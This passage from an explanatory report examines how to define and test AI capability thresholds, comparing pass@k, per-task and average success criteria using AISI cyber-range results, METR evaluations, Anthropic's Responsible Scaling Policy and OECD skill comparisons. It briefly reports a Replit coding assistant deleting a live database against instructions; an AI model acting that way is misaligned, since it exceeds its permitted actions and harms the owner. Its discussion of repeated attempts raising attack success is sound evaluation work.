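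Forecasts over a shorter range are more accurate. For 104 combinations of model and benchmark, Tironi and colleagues fitted mixtures of beta distributions to ten runs per task and checked the predictions against results from 80 runs. Their predictions of pass^60 were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points when they used the observed rates directly. These results don't contradict the warning about 1,000 attempts, because a forecast can have a small error in percentage points and still be badly wrong about rare failures. Failure rates of 1 per cent and 0.001 per cent, for example, differ by a factor of 1,000 but by only about one percentage point.

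### What repeated attempts do to a threshold

Suppose a policy applies once a model has an 80 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task. All three models succeed in 67 per cent of single runs, so none reaches that threshold in one attempt. But if someone needs only one success, and failures have few consequences and are easy to recognise, model A reaches 89 per cent in two attempts and the mixed model reaches 83 per cent in three, while model B stays at 67 per cent.

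Repeated attempts matter even more when the single-run rate is low. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success on every task has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts, even though its single-run rate is well below a 50 per cent threshold. When a model can try again, within-task randomness makes it more capable than its single-run rate suggests.

The same randomness makes a model less dependable when it has to succeed every time. Model A would succeed on all ten of ten runs for only one task in fifty, while model B would do so for two thirds of its tasks, and testing each task once would be enough to identify them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures this consistency as the average of (2p_i − 1)², which is 1 for model B and only 0.12 for model A.

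These differences appear only when the models repeat the same task. If each model makes one run at ten different tasks drawn at random, all three have the same 2 per cent chance of succeeding on all ten and the same near-certainty of succeeding on at least one. Model B's fixed failures therefore protect a particular target that it always fails on, but give little protection against someone who would accept any of ten equally hard targets.

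Someone who can choose which task to try next should also switch after a failure, unless the model is like model A. The mixed model has a 34 per cent chance on a task it has just failed and a 67 per cent chance on a new one. Pass@k doesn't account for switching, because it assumes k attempts at every task. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) converts pass@k into the share of problems a model solves for a given cost, which is more relevant to someone with many tasks and a limited budget.

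A high pass@k with a low single-run success rate may also be an early sign that more training could help. The model can already produce a solution, and training may make it do so more often, as it did for the Qwen model that became more consistent on business tasks. Milletarì and Kundu caution that pass@k does not predict or limit a model's performance after further training.

### When the formulas fail

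The formulas assume that runs are independent. If a server fault ruins every run on the same day, ten attempts that day are little better than one. Agents that reflect on their mistakes or repair code after seeing an error message may need fewer attempts than pass@k suggests. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such agents because the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. In customer service, an agent usually has only one chance to help each customer, so it may never get to try again.

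Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k attempts. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7 per cent of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5 per cent when the tests were used to choose from 100 attempts. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the attempt to which the model had given the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5 per cent, so most of the gain from repetition depended on being able to check the answers.

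The more attempts a model makes, the more likely an unreliable check is to accept at least one bad solution. If a test wrongly accepts 1 per cent of bad solutions, 100 attempts at an impossible task have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one false success.

Failures can also be expensive. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* mentions a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The owner of that database couldn't simply discard the failed attempt and start again. In an attack, a failure may alert the defenders. Suppose each failure has a probability d of ending the whole effort. Someone who keeps trying until they succeed or have to stop will succeed with probability

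p / (p + d(1 − p))

If p is 0.1 and half of all failures end the effort, the chance of eventual success is 18 per cent, even with no limit on attempts. If every failure ends it, the chance falls to the single-run rate of 10 per cent. How much repetition adds to a threatening capability therefore depends partly on the target's defences, which laboratory success rates don't measure.

### Three successes in ten attempts

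Evaluators sometimes report repeated attempts at a single difficult task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. One test used a simulated company network, known as a cyber range, which the Institute estimates would take human experts 20 hours to complete. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

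Its estimated success rate on this range is 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent by the Clopper–Pearson method, which Singh and Singh also use. If the true rate were 7 per cent, three or more successes in ten attempts would happen only about one time in forty. If it were 65 per cent, three or fewer would be about as rare. Across this interval, the chance of at least one success in another ten attempts ranges from about 50 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The chance of ten successes in a row is below 2 per cent even at the top of the interval.

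The test conditions were unusually favourable to repeated attempts. The range had no active defenders, and actions that would have set off security alerts carried no penalty. But each attempt used compute, up to a limit of 100 million tokens. The model was still making progress as it approached that limit, so a higher one might have turned some of the failures into successes.

The model succeeded in three of ten attempts at this range, so its results there are partly random. This doesn't show how it would do on other ranges that take experts 20 hours, because even a thousand attempts at one range can't show how success rates differ between ranges. The AI Security Institute also reports a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level security challenges, but this is an average over shorter tasks that test separate skills.

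The Institute's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview could not complete it, although it got stuck in the ordinary computer network rather than the industrial part. The two ranges may not be equally hard for people, so this isn't a clean measure of heterogeneity, but it does show that performance on one range can be a poor predictor of performance on another.

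Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the Institute's results from a month later for a newer version of the model, which completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on the first range could easily be luck, since two sets of ten attempts with the same 45 per cent success rate would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because, according to The Decoder, no model had completed that range before.

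## How can a human response-probability criterion be restated for an AI model?

In a human test, RP67 means that two thirds of the people at the cut score answer the item correctly. An AI threshold usually concerns a single model, so there is no group to average over. The two thirds must then refer to tasks, runs or both, which gives three possible criteria.

An average criterion requires the model's average success rate μ to reach two thirds over tasks drawn at random from a stated pool, such as programming tasks that take an expert four hours. A named-task criterion requires a per-task rate of two thirds on one named task, or on each task in a short list. A two-part criterion requires a per-task rate of at least p on at least a share q of the tasks, for example two thirds on at least 80 per cent of them.

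The table applies the average and two-part criteria to model A, which has the same success rate on every task, to model B, which always succeeds on some tasks and never on others, and to the mixed model with a ρ of 0.5.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks with a rate of at least two thirds | Average of two thirds | Two thirds on each of 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.67 | 100% | Met | Met |
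| Mixed model | 0.67 | 60% | Met | Not met |
| Model B | 0.67 | 67% | Met | Not met |

Model A passes a named-task criterion on any task the evaluator names, but model B passes it on its 67 tasks and fails it on the other 33.

A model's average success rate is a poor guide to whether it meets the two-part criterion. A model could meet the criterion with an average of 53 per cent if it succeeded two thirds of the time on 80 per cent of the tasks and never on the rest. Another could miss it with an average of almost 93 per cent, by always succeeding on slightly fewer than 80 per cent of the tasks and succeeding slightly less than two thirds of the time on the others. A model like A needs an average of 67 per cent to meet the criterion, and a model like B needs 80 per cent. If the success rates follow a beta distribution with a ρ of 0.5, the model needs an average of about 83 per cent.

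### Matching the criterion to the threat

If the concern is one specific act, such as breaking into a particular kind of control system, the named-task criterion is the right one. An average of 67 per cent over similar tasks doesn't show whether the model can do this one. The named task has to resemble the real threat closely, and it may no longer be a valid test if the task or its solution ends up in a model's training data.

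There is a strong case for using the plain average, μ, to measure a broad capability, because it is exactly the chance that the model succeeds on one run of a task picked at random from the pool, however the per-task rates are spread. The two-part criterion can favour a model that is less likely to succeed on such a task. Suppose a third model always succeeds on 79 per cent of the tasks and succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the rest. It would complete about 92 per cent of random tasks but fail the criterion, whereas model A meets the criterion and would complete 67 per cent.

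The two-part criterion can also turn a small change in success rate into a large change in the result. If model A's rate on every task fell from 0.67 to 0.66, it would lose only one success in every hundred runs, but the share of tasks on which it reaches two thirds would drop from 100 per cent to zero. An average changes gradually, so the only abrupt change is in whether it meets the threshold.

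A two-part criterion suits claims about both dependability and breadth. To say that a model can "reliably complete a majority" of some kind of work, an evaluator might require it to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time on each of more than half the tasks. Here p is the success rate required on each task, and q is the share of tasks on which the model must reach it. With a low p, the criterion can serve as an early warning because it counts every task that the model can do at least occasionally.

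A model's average success rate depends on which tasks are in the pool. When METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, its estimate of GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to chance, and says the exercise showed how important it is to define the distribution of tasks being measured. A threshold defined on "four-hour programming tasks" can move by a similar amount if its definition doesn't specify who picks the tasks and how.

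### What it costs to check each task

An average needs only one run per task, but per-task rates need many. Suppose an evaluator runs each task eight times and passes it if at least six runs succeed, six being the smallest number that is at least two thirds of eight. A task on which the model's true rate is one half passes with probability

(28 + 8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 37/256 = 0.14

where 28, 8 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get six, seven and eight successes. If the true rate is exactly two thirds, the probability is

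(28 × 2⁶ + 8 × 2⁷ + 2⁸) / 3⁸ = 3,072/6,561 = 0.47

So a task that just meets the criterion fails the check more than half the time. The effect on a whole set of tasks depends on the model.

| Model | Tasks that truly reach two thirds | Tasks expected to pass with six of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of 0.60 on every task | 0% | 32% |
| Model A | 100% | 48% |
| Mixed model | 60% | 58% |
| Model B | 67% | 67% |

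The count is about right for the mixed model and model B, because few of their success rates are close to two thirds or because the errors in the two directions nearly cancel. It is badly wrong for model A, which meets the two-part criterion on every task. The evaluator would expect to pass model A on only about 48 of 100 tasks and would report that it falls far short of 80.

The evaluator could lower the pass mark to four successes in eight, which would pass 91 per cent of the tasks with a true success rate of two thirds. A developer may prefer this if missing a dangerous capability is the worse mistake. However, it would also pass 64 per cent of the tasks with a true rate of one half, and no other pass mark on eight runs separates the two rates well either.

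About 60 runs per task would usually distinguish a success rate of one half from one of two thirds. If the evaluator requires 36 successes in 60, a task with a rate of one half passes about 8 per cent of the time and a task with a rate of two thirds about 89 per cent. The pass mark is set below two thirds, at 60 per cent of the runs, because a pass mark of exactly two thirds would fail roughly half of the tasks whose true rate is two thirds, however many runs there were. The evaluator has to accept some range of rates within which a task may either pass or fail. Narrowing that range takes more runs. With errors of 10 per cent in each direction, distinguishing a rate of 60 per cent from one of two thirds takes about 340 runs per task.

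Stopping once a task's result is certain can save some runs. A task the model always completes reaches 36 successes after 36 runs, and one it never completes can no longer pass after 25. But 100 tasks could still take up to 6,000 runs, whereas METR says its whole evaluation of a model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks.

### Estimating the share without classifying the tasks

For a two-part criterion, the evaluator only needs to know how many tasks reach a two-thirds success rate, not which ones. The evaluator can estimate this with fewer runs by fitting a distribution of success rates to the results, as in the beta-binomial model, and calculating the share of it that lies above two thirds. For the mixed model, eight runs at each of 100 tasks would give an estimate near 60 per cent. Even if the 100 rates were known exactly, the margin of error for the wider pool of tasks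 would be about 10 points either way, which is small enough to conclude that the model falls short of 80 per cent.

For model A, the fit would show almost no spread between tasks, with a common success rate between about 64 and 70 per cent. The estimated share of tasks with a success rate above two thirds could then be near zero or near 100 per cent, so the evaluator should report the common rate and its margin of error rather than the share.

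The estimate also depends on the shape chosen for the curve, because eight runs per task don't fully determine the distribution of success rates. An evaluator can check how much this choice matters by fitting more than one shape. The method doesn't identify which tasks the model can do, so it can't be used for a named-task criterion.

### Why 99 per cent needs more and cleaner tasks

Some tasks need a success rate far above two thirds. METR mentions that tasks where reliability is critical and the output is hard to check may not be worth automating if the success rate is below 98 per cent.

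METR's figure of about 300 diverse tasks per length band agrees with a simple calculation. A model with an average success rate of exactly 99 per cent has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 per cent, chance of completing 300 random tasks without a failure. Completing all 300 is therefore fairly good evidence that the model's average is above 99 per cent. But a model with a true average of 99.5 per cent would fail at least one of the 300 tasks about 78 per cent of the time, so an evaluator who wants such a model to pass reliably needs even more tasks.

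The same arithmetic applies to runs of a single task. Showing a 99 per cent success rate on one task takes about 300 runs without a failure. A two-part criterion with p at 99 per cent would take about 300 such runs on each task, or 30,000 runs for a set of 100 tasks. If the criterion is an average across tasks, repeating a task can't replace adding new ones.

The tasks also have to be almost free of faults. At a two-thirds threshold, three broken tasks in 300 hardly matter, but at 99 per cent they account for every failure the threshold allows. METR therefore asks for a scoring error rate far below 1 per cent. On its page of current measurements, METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, presumably because models come near 99 per cent only on short ones, and that very short tasks are harder to design and to time people on. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at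 a similar pace to those at 50 and 80 per cent, whose trends are very similar. That may help with forecasting, but a developer can't use it to work out a given model's current horizon at higher reliability.

### Anthropic's one success in ten

Anthropic (2023) included a two-part criterion with a very low p in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. The test looked for early signs that a model could copy itself, gather resources and survive without human help, using tasks that a domain expert could complete in roughly two to eight hours. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

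Anthropic accepted one success in ten because it thought a model with a 10 per cent success rate could probably be improved to a much higher one without much trouble. It set the threshold at half of the tasks to leave a safety margin. Each attempt could cost up to about $1,000, so ten tries at each of the five example tasks could cost $50,000. Sixty tries at one task, enough for a usable decision about a success rate of two thirds, could cost $60,000.

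The main text of the same policy described the threshold as a "50% aggregate success rate", which sounds like an average over runs. The two criteria would give very different results. A model with a 7 per cent chance of success on every task has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten runs, so it would pass three or more of the five tasks about half the time. A model that always succeeded on two tasks and never on the other three would average 40 per cent and stay below the threshold. It may be right for an early warning to flag the first model more readily than the second, given Anthropic's reasoning about how easily an occasional success can become a regular one.

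People also disagreed about whether the threshold applied to the listed tasks or to a wider pool. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant argued that the policy required stricter safeguards for any model that scored 50 per cent on the listed tasks. Another pointed out that the appendix described the five tasks as examples and placeholders, and concluded that the threshold referred to a whole distribution of tasks with certain properties. The first participant then accepted this reading. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy had been ambiguous.

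Anthropic dropped the rule from its policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a threshold for models that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company, or could dramatically speed up AI development. A critic from SaferAI, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, complained that replacing numbers with descriptions made it harder to hold anyone to the commitment. Someone replied that the old policy had never been very precise either, since it used placeholder tasks, and the confusion over "aggregate" supports this.

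Individual tests still had numerical thresholds. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic applied an average criterion, much like the later one for Sonnet 4.6, to 42 hard software problems. It applied a named-task criterion to a single exercise, written by METR, which was to write an efficient program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. An attempt succeeded if its F1 score, which combines the share of duplicates the program finds with the share of its deletions that are correct, was at least 80 per cent. The threshold was success in 20 per cent of attempts.

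Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so Anthropic judged that both had crossed the 20 per cent threshold. The evidence is much stronger for Opus 4. A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would do at least as well as Opus 4 about 3 per cent of the time, but at least as well as Sonnet 4 about 21 per cent of the time. Anthropic was using the test to rule out a capability, so wrongly judging that a model had crossed the threshold was safer than wrongly judging that it had not. Anthropic then stopped using the test for that purpose.

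Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moves further from fixed tests. It says that Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it asks developers for strong arguments that their models are safe. Its working threshold for automated AI research is a model that could compress two years of the progress made between 2018 and 2024 into one year, and this definition includes no success rate. If success rates form part of the argument for or against a model, someone still has to decide whether they are proportions of tasks or of runs.

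### Placing AI on an adult skills survey

The OECD has compared AI directly with people on a scale built on a 67 per cent response probability. Its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) tests literacy and numeracy and sorts both questions and adults into levels. According to *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, someone in the middle of Level 2 would score close to 67 per cent on a test made up of Level 2 questions. The criterion is therefore an average success rate over questions of a stated difficulty.

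The AI figures in the comparison came from expert judgement, not from running any system. In 2021, eleven computer scientists judged whether the AI techniques of the time could answer each of 57 literacy questions, given up to a year and $1 million to adapt them. AI was counted as able to answer a question if most of the experts who gave a definite opinion said it could. By this measure, AI could answer 80 per cent of the questions, compared with an expected 67 per cent for adults at Level 3 and 86 per cent for adults at Level 4. The OECD concluded that AI could potentially outperform a large part of the population on the test.

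This is a sound way, in principle, to compare expected total scores. But the adults' figures are probabilities, while the method treats each question as either possible or impossible for AI, so AI looks like model B whatever its real behaviour. The majority vote also distorts AI's score, because if 60 per cent of the experts said yes to every question, AI would get 100 per cent. This was a problem in numeracy, where five experts rated AI low on most questions and five thought it could answer most of them, so a single vote often decided the result.

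A single human level may not fit an AI system. The OECD reports that AI could answer around 70 per cent of the questions at Level 3 and around 70 per cent of those at Level 4 and above. Literally applying a two-thirds average to the harder questions would put AI at Level 4 or higher, but its total score was below that of Level 4 adults. The result for the hardest questions also rests on only ten questions with a majority either way, so one fewer success would have lowered it to 60 per cent.

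The ratings are long out of date as a guide to what AI can do, and the experts expected AI to solve both tests by 2026. The OECD has since moved to its AI Capability Indicators, which place AI on nine five-level scales, at the highest level where it shows "robust and reliable performance". The OECD also describes each level by what AI can do "accurately and consistently". These words suggest that AI must succeed at a high rate on nearly every task, as in a two-part criterion, but the OECD's account of the method gives no value for p or q.

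### What to tell a panel

No one appears to have published a cut score for an AI model set by the bookmark method. In the nearest work, AI models help set the cut score for human test-takers. Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, had language models estimate how borderline students would do on exam questions. The models' estimates correlated somewhat better with the questions' actual difficulty than the teachers' did (0.55 versus 0.44), and the two sets of estimates led to similar pass rates.

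To adapt a bookmark panel for AI, its members should picture a borderline model, the least capable one that would justify the extra safeguards. They should judge groups of tasks rather than single tasks, because the order of difficulty is different for models than for people. A borderline model might fail an early task in the booklet and complete several later ones, leaving no sensible place for a bookmark. With groups of, say, one-hour, two-hour and four-hour tasks, panelists could mark the first group for which they would answer no to one of these questions.

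| Criterion | Question for the panel |
|---|---|
| Average | Picture 100 different tasks drawn at random from this group. The model tries each of them once. Would it complete at least 67? |
| Named task | Picture the model trying this one task 100 times, with no memory of earlier attempts. Would at least 67 attempts succeed? |
| Two-part | Picture 100 different tasks from this group, with 100 fresh attempts at each. On at least 80 of the tasks, would 67 or more attempts succeed? |

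A named task has no groups to go through, so the panel would compare candidate tasks and decide which ones the borderline model could do at that rate. The two-part question is hard to picture, so a panel may do better to agree first on what counts as dependable and then on how much of the field the model has to cover.

The instructions should also state which tools the system being judged has, how much computing it may use on each attempt, and whether anyone picks the best of several attempts. The OECD's experts were told to imagine one system for each test, but some judged each question as a separate problem that a specialised system might solve. They gave higher ratings than the experts who imagined a general system.

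A panel setting a threshold should first say how many of the 100 attempts would succeed and then, separately, how sure it is. The OECD's scale, which ran from "0% – No, AI cannot do it" to "100% – Yes, AI can do it", deliberately combined an expert's certainty with the AI's ability. An answer of 75 per cent meant that AI could probably do the task, not that it would succeed three times in four.

Few panelists will have watched a model attempt the same task dozens of times, so testers should show them real records, including tasks the model completed in all eight of its runs, in five of eight and in none. Human panels see population shares before the last round. An AI panel could instead see which existing models would cross the proposed threshold, with the margin of error for each. Because the 2004 panelists mostly failed to adjust their bookmarks to the response probability, testers should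 give some tables of panelists a response probability of 80 per cent instead of 67 and check whether they set the same threshold as the others.
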